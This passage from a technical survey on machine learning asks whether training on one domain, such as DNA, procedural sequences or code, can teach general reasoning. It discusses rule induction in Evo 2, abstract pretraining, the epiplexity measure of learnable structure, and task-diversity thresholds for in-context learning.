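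When the second type of story made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems of that type at least once in 128 attempts. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses are very unlikely to explain the result.

This result is some of the clearest support for the unlocking view from a model with no general training. The model learned long chains of reasoning in one setting, and a few very simple examples were enough for later training to extend them to another. But that later training included 100,000 problems from the new setting, so the simple examples were not solely responsible. Both settings also used the same arithmetic and the same kinds of relationship, so moving from zoo animals to school teachers mainly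 required new words. Moving from programs to legal disputes would also require ways of weighing evidence that few programs contain.

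## What carries over from data that contain no human language

Unlike most code and mathematics, genomes and strings of nested brackets generated by a short program contain no prose. Researchers have looked for rule induction in a model trained on DNA. They have also tested whether training a model on generated sequences helps it learn text afterwards.

### Rule induction in a genome model

Breslow and colleagues tested Evo 2, the DNA model, and Qwen3 on the same 100 hidden rules, each of which turns one eight-bit string into another. Thirty rules are simple operations, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and the other 70 chain two operations. For Evo 2, the researchers wrote 0 and 1 as two randomly chosen nucleotides and put a third nucleotide between examples. For Qwen3, they used random digits in the same way. They chose the symbols anew for each trial, so neither model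 could rely on a fixed code.

Suppose A stands for 0, C for 1 and G for the gap between examples. A prompt with two examples might be:

```
ACACCCAAAAAAAACCGCCAAACCAAAAACAACGCACCACAC
```

No marker separates an input from its output. In bits, the first example is 01011100 followed by 00000011, the second is 11000110 followed by 00001001, and the final input is 10110101. In the first example, the output starts with four zeros and ends in 0011, which could be the input's second half, 1100, either reversed or with every bit flipped. The second example rules out reversal, because 0110 reversed is still 0110, but the output ends in 1001. The rule is therefore to flip every bit and then set the first half to zeros. The correct continuation is 00001010, or `AAAACACA`. Given 128 examples of this rule, the largest Evo 2 model was right in seven of eight trials and the largest Qwen3 model in two.

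The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all 100 rules, with eight trials per rule. The standard errors are 2 to 4 points.

| Model | Weights | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 1 billion | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
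| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13.5 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

Accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling of the number of examples, just under four for the largest Evo 2 model.

The evidence for rule induction is that scores rise with more examples. The scores with one example mean little, because about a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones, and models given one example produced many such strings whatever the rule. Always guessing the most common output beats Evo 2 when there is only one example, but this strategy does not improve with more examples. The largest Evo 2 model was clearly ahead of it from 16 examples onwards, and the smallest from 64.

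Evo 2's lead over Qwen3 does not show that DNA teaches rule induction better than text does. Long runs of a few repeated symbols are normal in a genome but rare in text. Even with 128 examples, the largest Qwen3 model managed to copy its input unchanged in only one trial out of eight, though it does this easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the researchers used ordinary 0s and 1s, probably because its training data included such strings. The researchers present their result as proof that Evo 2 is capable of rule induction, and do not claim that it is better at it than Qwen3.

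The two families also differed in how much they gained from scale. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate of improvement with added examples more than doubled from the smallest to the largest. Evo 2 improved from 1 to 7 billion weights but not from 7 to 40 billion, although the largest model took about 22 times as much compute to train as the 7-billion-weight one. The largest model still got more than half its answers wrong, so it had room to improve. This result is relevant to frontier-scale training because Evo 2 is unusually close to the frontier for a one-domain model. By the usual rule of thumb, its largest version took nearly a quarter of the compute of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Three model sizes and one family of puzzles are too few to establish a ceiling, but the results don't support the expectation that scale alone would turn a genome model into a general reasoner.

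Evo 2's abilities also seem to reflect its domain. It was better than Qwen3 at copying or flipping a whole string, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on counting, such as finding whether 0s or 1s are in the minority, and at some simple shifts. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo 2's training data contained few shifts because inserting or deleting a single nucleotide can ruin a protein, so such changes are rare in surviving DNA. With only eight trials per rule, the individual comparisons are rough.

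The team also tested Evo 2 on a biology task, deciding whether a stretch of human DNA was a promoter, a region where a cell starts to read a gene. The 7-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 48.2% with one labeled example to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. Shuffling the labels on the 16 examples lowered accuracy to 50.2%, about what guessing would score, so the model was learning from the labels.

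These results are evidence of rule induction, the weakest of the three tests. They are not evidence of reasoning over many steps, because the rules combine at most two operations and the model writes its eight-letter answer without intermediate steps. The experiment doesn't test direct performance, because Evo 2 can't read a question in English, or quick adaptation, because the researchers did not train Evo 2 on text.

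### Abstract data before text

Experiments on quick adaptation have mostly used much smaller models and data that a program can generate. Researchers train a network on abstract sequences, such as strings of brackets, and then on ordinary text, and compare it with a network trained only on the text. Because brackets and English words share no tokens, researchers usually discard two parts of the network between the stages: the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token, and the output layer, which produces the predictions. Any benefit must therefore come from the layers in between.

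In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated their data with very simple algorithms. In some sequences, the model has to sort a list, reverse it, remove the duplicates or merge it with another list. Others consist of balanced brackets. The symbols mean nothing, and no sequence is much longer than 128 tokens.

The team first tested what tiny networks learn from such practice. In one test, a network had to retrieve a particular value from a list of 30 labeled values. After training on this task, a fresh network was right about 11% of the time, while a network that had first learned to balance brackets was right 98% of the time. The benefit disappeared when the team shuffled the symbols within each practice sequence, which changed their order but not how often each appeared. Accuracy also fell steeply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so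 the network had gained more than a convenient range of starting values.

They then trained larger models on 655 million tokens of web text, 1 billion of documented code or 1.6 billion of informal mathematics. A model first trained on 2.1 million abstract tokens needed only 55% of the web text or 67% of the code to reach the final loss of a model trained without them. For mathematics, 10.4 million abstract tokens reduced the requirement to 86%. In the web-text experiment, each abstract token replaced about 140 tokens of text. This ratio held only for a small initial amount of abstract data, and adding more often brought no further gain. The team still found improvements in models with 1.3 billion weights and with about 10 billion tokens of later training.

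The data in Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, are more varied. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all update at once based on their neighbors' states. Lee's team used 12 by 12 grids whose cells had ten possible states. A tiny neural network with random weights served as the update rule, and each sequence had a new rule. To predict the next grid, the language model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it, so it practiced rule induction almost exclusively. Evo 2, by contrast, picked up this ability as a by-product of predicting DNA.

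Lee and colleagues trained models with 0.4 to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of this material, then on 4 to 98 billion tokens of web text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. In a model with 1.6 billion weights, starting with the automata data lowered the final perplexity on web text from 14.66 to 13.82, a drop of about 0.09 bits of loss per token. Perplexity fell from 8.11 to 7.70 on mathematics and from 1.92 to 1.84 on code.

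In the control runs, training the model first on the same amount of nested brackets instead of automata lowered perplexity on web text only to 14.36, and training it first on 164 million tokens of other web text made no difference. Even 1.6 billion tokens of text helped less than the automata did. The model was going to train on 9 billion tokens of text anyway, so a little more beforehand taught it almost nothing new, whereas the automata gave it concentrated practice at finding a hidden rule.

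Better text prediction brought only a slight improvement in reasoning. After further training on mathematics and on the practice problems for GSM8K, the school word problems, the model trained first on automata solved 4.4% of the test problems on a single attempt, compared with 3.8% for the ordinary model. With 32 attempts per problem, the models solved 37.9% and 36.6%. On HumanEval, the programming test, the difference could have been due to chance.

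Formal logic looks like a more direct way to teach reasoning. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) built their practice data from 247 rules of inference. A program starts from a conclusion, such as "Q or P", and works backward to statements that would prove it: "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". It can then break down each of those in the same way. Given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, the model has to write the next step. It was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of these derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. That is far more text than the experiments with sorting and brackets used, although the model had only 254 million weights.

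At the end, the derivations had lowered perplexity by just 1%, the same as an equal amount of brackets. The difference was larger on 17 tests of simple language skills, such as forming plurals or finding a fact in a passage:

| Data before text | Average score on 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Logic derivations | 87.4% |
| Nested brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| List operations | 76.8% |

These scores warrant some caution because the team trained each version only once and kept only tasks on which at least one model with abstract practice had reached 80%, a filter that may favor such models. The team also reports that the logic model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer text tokens than the ordinary model. The ordinary model finished at 77.3%, so its score must have reached 80% and then fallen, which suggests that scores moved by several points between checkpoints. The experiment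 suggests that practice with proofs helps a small model acquire language skills, but it leaves open whether the practice helps the model reason with them, because the team did not test logical reasoning in English.

### Which parts of the model carry the benefit

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers let the model use information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store much of the model's knowledge. After the automata stage, Lee and colleagues reset one kind of layer at a time to random values, then trained the model on text or code. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm. Resetting the feed-forward layers improved results on web text and made almost no difference on code.

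The team also found that models that had just been trained on the automata had 22 times as many units behaving as induction heads as untrained models did. An induction head is a small unit in the attention layers that finds the last time the current token appeared and picks out what came next. If "Ana" followed "Aunt" earlier in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "Ana" when "Aunt" appears again. This is close to the simplest skill that could explain a good result on quick adaptation. It is useful in almost any text, but a model needs much more to solve a problem it has not seen before.

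Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test and got a different result for English. Keeping only the attention layers worked best for code without comments, which agrees with the automata results. But keeping only the feed-forward layers worked better for ordinary prose, reducing the web text a model needed from 55% to 42% of the usual amount. The two teams used different practice data, which may explain the conflict. In Jiang's tests on tiny networks, the best part to keep varied with the type of practice and the later task.

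In one of those tests, each of two kinds of abstract data supplied something that the other left out. The researchers built a network from the attention layers of a model trained to remove duplicates and the feed-forward layers of a model trained on a cellular automaton. After further training, the combined network averaged 89% on four tasks involving recall, addition and sorting, compared with 81% for the best network first trained on only one kind of abstract data and 57% for a network that started from scratch.

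### Whether the benefit lasts

A head start matters little at frontier scale if ordinary training soon makes up for it. The perplexity results differ on whether it does. In Lee's largest experiment, a model with 3 billion weights kept its advantage of about 6% through 98 billion tokens of text, or 33 tokens per weight. Cheng's much smaller model was trained on about 400 tokens per weight, and its gain from any kind of abstract data was no more than 1%. Loss falls so slowly by that stage that matching even a 1% gain may take a fair amount of extra text. Still, Qwen3's 14-billion-weight model was trained on about 2,600 tokens per weight, far more than in either experiment.

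In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small models on abstract sequences, then on written formulas for 250,000 molecules. Training on brackets, which also appear in those formulas, gave an early lead that mostly vanished after several passes through the molecules. Training on reversing sequences gave a smaller early lead but the best final results, reducing the error on one chemical property by 4.8%. A model's early progress in a new domain can therefore be a poor guide to what it has retained.

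Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, looked for benefits that perplexity does not measure. Their practice data simulate a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be removed. If the operations are "add 4, add 7, remove, add 2", the model must output the remaining items, 2 and 4. They used about 1% of the training budget for this practice, then trained models with 135 and 360 million weights on 2.7 and 7.2 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 questions with supporting passages.

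The stack practice did not improve text prediction, and the larger model became slightly worse at it. Yet on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each take two to four steps to answer, the smaller model's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 38.1 to 42.0. It also rose by 2.2 points on a second set of questions and by 0.9 on a third. The gains came from questions in which one answer leads to the next, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Scores did not improve consistently on questions that compare two facts, such as which of two films is older.

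A close variant of the task failed. The researchers replaced the stack with a queue, in which the oldest item leaves first, so that the same four operations would leave 7 and 2. Models trained on the queue predicted text about as well as the others but answered questions worse than models with no abstract practice. This difference between the stack and the queue would have been hard to predict from the tasks themselves. It makes it hard to attribute the stack's gain to a general warm-up, and it counts against the view that structured data of any kind teaches reasoning.

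The advantage was present at every point where the team stopped the text training and fine-tuned the model, up to the full 2.7 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the advantage persists, but only up to 20 tokens per weight. Among the larger experiments, only Cheng's followed such skills for longer. Its logic model was still 10 points ahead of the ordinary one after 100 billion tokens, but the model that had practiced list operations had no advantage left.

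### A better start or reasoning already present

In all the experiments with text, the abstract stage made a model better at learning something later. None of them shows that the model could already reason about the world when that stage ended. In most cases the researchers had discarded the embeddings, so the network could not have read any words. Every model tested on questions in English had first been trained on billions of tokens of text, and usually fine-tuned on similar questions too.

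The timing of the practice supports this reading. Shinnick and colleagues found that the stack data helped less when inserted partway through the text training, and not at all when added after it. They infer that early practice gives a model abilities that ordinary models lack, but it more likely changes what the model goes on to learn from text. If the stack data had taught a finished ability, adding it last should have worked at least as well, because the model would have had no time to forget it. Training on code first may also have helped Aryabumi's model by changing what it learned from text.

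This order is encouraging for the unlocking view, but the savings are much smaller than the view requires. Abstract training reduced the text a model needed to 55% in Jiang's web-text experiment and to between 63 and 77% in Lee's, while the view requires a reduction to about 1%. These figures are for predicting text, which depends heavily on vocabulary and facts that no automaton can supply, so the saving might be larger on a pure test of reasoning. The abstract stage was also small, at most a few percent of the text that followed, and a frontier-scale run on one domain would reverse those proportions.

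Extending the abstract stage may not help. Friedemann and colleagues varied its length for five practice tasks and then fine-tuned the models directly on a chemical property. For four of the five, the benefit grew, peaked and then disappeared, and the models with the most practice often did worse than networks with no practice. The decline set in as the models came close to mastering the practice task, which suggests that they had become too specialized. The exception was the cellular automata, the only task the models never learned to solve. A corpus of real programs or genomes would be even harder to master than the automata, so a long training run on one might avoid the decline, provided that what remained to be learned was still useful elsewhere.

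## Measuring how much reusable structure a dataset holds

A long training run on one domain is worthwhile only if the data contain enough for the model to keep learning. The final loss doesn't show whether they do, because a model may reach a given loss almost at once or only after learning a great deal. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much the model had to learn, called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

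### Structure and apparent randomness

Imagine sending someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender could first transmit a program that predicts the data, then whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program costs more to send but may leave less to correct. Finzi and colleagues look for the program *P* that minimizes the total,

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

among all programs that run within a time limit *T*. Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, *X* is the dataset, and E is an average over datasets from the same source. The length of the best program is the epiplexity. The second term is the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that looks random to a learner with that much compute.

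A record of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives heads and tails equal odds. The sequence 010101… has almost none either, because a very short program predicts all of it. The best program for the tests of greatest common divisors described earlier would include Euclid's algorithm, which saves about nine bits on every test.

The time limit separates epiplexity from older measures of information. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long string of digits. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible seed, so by the older measures the string contains little more information than the seed. A learner with realistic compute can't do that, so the digits look random to it.

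### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers use a trained neural network as the program. Counting its weights would overstate what it has learned, since a large network trained on little data has absorbed little. The simple estimate adds up, over the whole of training,

(loss at that step) − (loss of the final model on the same data)

Suppose a sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch using the network's current predictions, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that batch, and both networks then train on the batch. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. If the receiver had started with the trained network, sending the data would have taken only as many bits as that network's loss on the data. The difference is the number of bits needed to send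 the network itself, which equals the area between the loss curve and its final level.

Here is an invented example with two datasets, server logs and programs. The figures are average losses in bits per token.

| Stage of training | Server logs | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| First billion tokens | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Second billion | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Third billion | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Fourth billion | 2.0 | 2.2 |
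| Fifth billion | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Final model | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both models end at a loss of 2.0. For the logs, the sum is 0.3 billion bits, or about 38 megabytes. For the programs, it is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.8 billion bits, or 475 megabytes. The logs contain timestamps and random identifiers that no model could predict, plus a simple format that a model learns quickly. The programs look equally unpredictable at the end of training, but the model had to learn almost 13 times as much to reach that loss.

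Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one description length from another, but each is only an upper limit on the shortest possible length, so the difference is not a limit on anything. They also don't show that the network can be decoded within the time allowed. Their rigorous method trains a second network on text generated by the first and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions, which takes two to ten times as long. The simple estimate was usually several times larger, but both methods ranked datasets in a similar order. The simple estimate is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how many bits of structure one contains.

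### Three simple rules

The team's clearest demonstration uses elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the grids that Lee's team used to prepare models for text. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors, which allows 256 rules. The researchers trained language models to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later.

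- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, leaving the original row shifted 48 places. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing more to learn, so both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbor, but reverses the result if the cell itself or its right neighbor is on. After 48 steps the outcome looked random to the models. Their loss didn't fall, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity close to zero.
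- Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. The models could predict some of this, and their loss kept falling slowly as training continued. Epiplexity was high.

A table of eight on-or-off entries can specify any of these rules, so the length of a rule does not indicate how much a model can learn from its results.

The amount of reusable structure also depends on the learner. In a later test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models write out the row at 16 points along the way instead of giving the answer directly. With little compute, these models did worse than the others. Above a certain amount of compute, they did better, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. They had probably learned the rule and were running it step by step, so they no longer needed a long list of patterns and collisions. A lower estimate can therefore reflect better understanding,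 although the researchers expect this to be rare with natural data.

### The order of a chess game

The second demonstration uses game records from the chess website Lichess. One version of the data gives the moves and then the final board position, while the other gives the final position first. Both contain the same games, and in classical information theory the order does not affect the total information.

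The order of the moves and the final board in the data affected the results for models with between 1 million and 160 million weights. Working out the final board from the moves is routine bookkeeping, while predicting the moves from the final board requires inferring how the game could have led there. Putting the board first gave both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, though the gap disappeared when the models had little compute.

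The researchers then fine-tuned a model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The models were equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The researchers conclude that the harder order had forced that model to build a richer understanding of positions.

That may be right, but the format of the tasks is a simpler explanation. The judging task gave the model a board and required an answer. The board-first model was trained entirely to predict what came after a board, while in the other model's data the board always came last. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which were written as sequences of moves, a format common in both models' training data. Both tasks were also about chess, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to another subject.

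### Whether a closed domain can generate new information

These experiments help answer an objection to training on generated proofs or self-play. In classical information theory, processing data cannot add information. The objection is that if a short program generates all the training data, a model can learn no more from the data than the program already contained.

AlphaZero is an awkward case for this argument. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training method is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights and plays at a superhuman level. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would need an impossible amount of compute. AlphaZero's network encodes strategy that lets it play well with a feasible amount.

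The same is true of mathematics. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, which explains the paper, points out that a short program could list every theorem Lean accepts by checking every possible string of symbols. For a learner with unlimited compute, mathematics would therefore contain very little information. A learner with limited compute does better to store the lemmas and methods that come up most often, which takes a much longer program.

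The objection fails because it assumes a learner with unlimited compute. Rule 54 is a counterexample, since a tiny rule applied to random rows gave the models a lot to learn.

A model may even have to learn procedures that played no part in producing its data. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and invent clues to fit. The team tested a simple version by running rule 30 for only four steps and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the model. The program that made the data only ran the rule forward, but the models learned to narrow down the hidden cells from the part of the result they had already seen. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells. This strengthens the case for sufficiency,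 because it means a corpus can teach inference even if producing it required none.

The reply has two limits. First, a generator has to produce data that are neither too easy nor too hard. Rules 15 and 30 are just as closed as rule 54, but models trained on them learned almost nothing. Second, computation can only bring out what follows from the starting point. AlphaZero discovered chess strategy that nobody had given it, but it could not learn from self-play how a jury weighs testimony.

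### Text, images and other data

Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of natural data, using the more rigorous method and 5 billion tokens of each. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small images had the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Even in text, structure was only a small part of the total information.

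For larger datasets, the team used published scaling laws. If loss falls towards its floor as (*D*₀/*D*)^β, where *D* is the number of training tokens and *D*₀ and β are constants for each kind of data, then the area under the curve is

*S* = β / (1 − β) · *D*₀^β · *D*^(1 − β)

This estimate assumes unlimited compute, so only the amount of data limits what the model can learn. With the paper's constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. A trillion image tokens contain about 14 billion bits if each token represents a small patch, and 1 to 5 billion if the images are stored pixel by pixel. A trillion video tokens contain about 7 billion bits. These figures come from the simple estimate, so they are probably several times too high. For text, β is 0.285, so ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure.

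This ranking agrees with experience, since models trained on text have proved useful for many more tasks than models trained on images. But it covers only a few kinds of data, and text differs from images in many other ways. Neither comparison includes code or mathematics.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues did include them in an August 2026 follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained five models with 124 million weights each, every one on 15 billion tokens from a different source: general web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, scientific papers from arXiv, and GitHub. They then tested all five on questions in English about school science, everyday tasks and similar subjects.

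Models whose data had higher epiplexity tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.88. Web pages ranked highest on both measures, while GitHub and the arXiv papers ranked lowest. Taken at face value, this counts against the sufficiency view, because the two sources closest to code and mathematics had the least structure and the least transfer.

However, five sources are very few, and Su and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The test questions are also much more like web pages than programs, so the GitHub model's low score may partly reflect limited English. To learn whether epiplexity predicts transfer in general, the team would also need tests that favor other sources, such as rule induction in code format.

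### Using epiplexity to choose and generate data

If epiplexity indicates how useful data are, developers could train on the data that raise it fastest. Finzi and colleagues noticed that an existing method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), already did something similar by favoring sources on which the loss was falling quickly. ADO gave higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, and better results on seven tasks and two unfamiliar collections of web text.

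Su and colleagues' method, EpiSelect, predicts how much structure the model would gain from more of each source and adjusts the mixture every 1,000 steps. They tested it on 30 sources of openly licensed text, and it seems to help a little. In models with 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3% with EpiSelect, 42.8% with ADO and 42.2% with no selection. In smaller models, EpiSelect and ADO were practically tied at 39.5% and 39.4%.

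Two side results matter more for training on one domain. On an older collection, a model trained only on web pages beat the one trained on ADO's mixture. A single source can therefore beat a mixture, but web pages cover almost every subject, so they are a single domain only in format. EpiSelect also estimates how much each source helps with every other. Most sources helped mainly with their own data, and only a few pairs showed a strong effect, often in just one direction. That fits the ceiling view, but the estimates started from a guess that already favored each source's own data, and they measure prediction, not reasoning.

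The team's other method, EpiGen, trains one copy of the small language model GPT-2 to generate text from which a second copy learns as much as possible. After this training and some fine-tuning, the second copy's average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, so training for epiplexity added only 0.7 points. The generated text also made the second copy worse at predicting real web pages.

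The method brought no improvement when both copies started from random weights, which is a reason for caution about closed domains. AlphaZero could start from random weights because the rules of the game determined which moves were legal and who had won. EpiGen had no such rules, so it could build only on what GPT-2 had learned from real text.

### What a high score for code or mathematics would leave open

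Epiplexity measures how much a model learns from a dataset, whatever the subject. Finzi and colleagues say that a high score doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task.

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* ("OOD" means outside the training distribution), shows that a dataset can contain more learnable structure than another and still be less useful for a later task. Li generated two datasets of short sequences. One had an elaborate, repetitive background and only rarely contained the clue needed for the later task. The other had a plainer background and nearly always contained the clue. The elaborate dataset scored higher on a simple measure of learned structure in all three runs. But when Li changed the background and tested the models on the task, those trained on the plainer dataset did better by 25 and 47 percentage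 points in two runs, and the third was almost a tie. Li's score was based on the lowest loss each model reached, not on the area under the loss curve, so the experiment doesn't test epiplexity itself. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the internal representations that models learn, finding that a method that is good at extracting structure may not make it useful.

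Epiplexity also counts memorized facts as structure. Suppose a corpus keeps referring to the same million people by their randomly assigned ten-digit phone numbers. Each number takes about 33 bits to store, so learning all of them adds some 33 million bits to the score. Euclid's algorithm is useful far more widely, but it fits into fewer than 20 characters of Python, or under 160 bits. Real code also contains many arbitrary facts, such as the names of functions in thousands of software libraries and the order of each function's inputs. A high score for code could come largely from such details, and a high score for mathematics from notation and standard definitions.

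A high score would therefore show that a model could keep learning from the domain's data for a long time, which was not true of the logs in the earlier example. It would not show that what the model learned also holds in other domains, or that the model could use it to answer a question in English.

The definition of epiplexity suggests a more direct test, because it can also measure how much structure a dataset holds for a learner that already has a particular model. In the quick adaptation test on hospital reports, researchers could measure the area between each model's loss curve and the same final loss. If the fresh network had to learn 4 billion bits and the code model only 3 billion, training on code would have supplied about a quarter of what the fresh network had to learn.

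## Whether more scale can replace variety in the data

A developer with only one domain's data can still build a larger model or train it for longer. Ordinary training runs can't show whether that would make up for the missing subjects, because a bigger corpus is usually also more varied. Several teams have separated size from variety by holding one fixed while changing the other, mostly in artificial experiments where they could count the tasks.

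### Recalling old tasks and solving new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers to infer numerical rules from examples. Each rule multiplies every number in a list by its own fixed amount and adds up the results. For example, a rule for pairs of numbers might be to double the first and subtract the second. A model could work out this rule from the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, then answer 4 for (3, 2). It could instead use whichever rule memorized in training best fit the examples. If that rule were "double the first and add the second", it would answer 8.

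The real puzzles had eight numbers in each input, up to 16 examples and small random errors in the answers. The main models all processed 128 million sequences, but the number of distinct rules behind those sequences varied. Models trained on up to 64 rules behaved like the memorizer, doing very well on those rules and badly on new ones. Models trained on tens of thousands of rules solved new ones about as well as the best possible statistical method.

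Training on more sequences from the same rules generally pushed the model towards memorizing when there were fewer than about 16,000 rules, but made it better at new rules when there were more than about 33,000. The diversity threshold, the variety of training tasks above which a model starts to solve tasks it was not trained on, therefore lay somewhere between those numbers.

This result weakens one premise of the ceiling view, that nothing in the training process favors models that reason well outside the training domain. Above the threshold, models learned the general method even though memorizing the rules would have given a lower training loss. Below the threshold, the ceiling view's prediction was right, and more of the same data made generalization worse.

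Larger models needed at least as many rules as smaller ones. A four-layer network crossed the threshold at 2,000 to 4,000 rules, whereas the main eight-layer network needed at least 16,000. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the main network did not change its threshold. A likely explanation is that a bigger network has more room to memorize. Weight decay, which discourages memorizing, lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate.

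Harder puzzles needed more rules. The threshold was roughly 16,000 rules for inputs of 8 numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. It roughly doubled each time the input length doubled, while the number of possible rules grows exponentially. This is encouraging for the sufficiency view because it suggests a corpus can teach a general method while covering only a tiny fraction of the tasks the method solves.

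*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same switch from memorizing to generalizing in other settings, including one based on drawing balls from urns. It is less clear whether models keep a general method once they learn it. Raventós's team trained its small networks four times as long and found the threshold unchanged. But *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of models that learn from documents on a limited number of topics, predicts that the general method eventually gives way to a specialized one, though later when there are more topics. If the same is true of real corpora, dozens of passes over the same code could undo a general skill learned in the first few.

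### How far apart the training tasks are

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test rules from the same range. One domain's data would cover only part of the range of reasoning tasks, which is closer to what Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They treated each rule as an arrow of fixed length, so that similar rules point in similar directions and the tips of all the arrows form a sphere. They trained only on rules within a certain angle of a chosen direction. These rules form a cap that covers half the sphere at 90 degrees and all of it at 180.

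With caps of less than about 120 degrees, the models did well on new rules inside the cap and worse on rules outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including on rules almost opposite the center of the cap. With a 120-degree cap, those rules were about 55 degrees from the nearest training rule.

Adding layers did not replace this kind of variety. Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers all changed over at about 120 degrees, as did networks whose inputs contained fewer or more numbers. But the angle depended on the type of problem. It was about 135 degrees when the answers contained random errors or when the model had to sort inputs into two classes. For more complicated rules, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the team defined the cap.

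A 120-degree cap covers three-quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, which the team used for most of its experiments. The models therefore learned to solve the last few percent of tasks after training on all the others, while a code corpus may cover far less of the range of human reasoning. However, models trained on caps as small as 45 degrees, which cover less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, still showed some ability on distant rules.

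Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying the number of rules in the training data and how widely the rules were spread, and found that both mattered. Models trained on many rules from a narrow range could handle new rules only if they resembled the old ones, while models trained on a few widely scattered rules failed on new rules of any kind. By analogy, a billion similar programs might not be enough to produce general reasoning, and neither might a single example of every kind of program.

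Goddard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which transformers failed on rules orthogonal to every rule in training, meaning that the new rules depended on features of the input that had never affected an answer. This may be the closer comparison for a model trained only on code that has to judge a witness, since a speaker's motives rarely affect what a program does.

### Skills that depend on simpler skills

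Variety can also help a model learn a single hard task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed this with parity, the task of determining whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

In the bits 1011, the first pair, 10, contains one 1, which is odd, and the second pair, 11, contains two, which is even. An odd number plus an even number is odd, so the four bits together have odd parity. A network that has learned to find the parity of each pair only has to combine two answers, but one trained only on all four bits has no such intermediate step to learn from, because knowing any three of the bits gives no clue to the answer.

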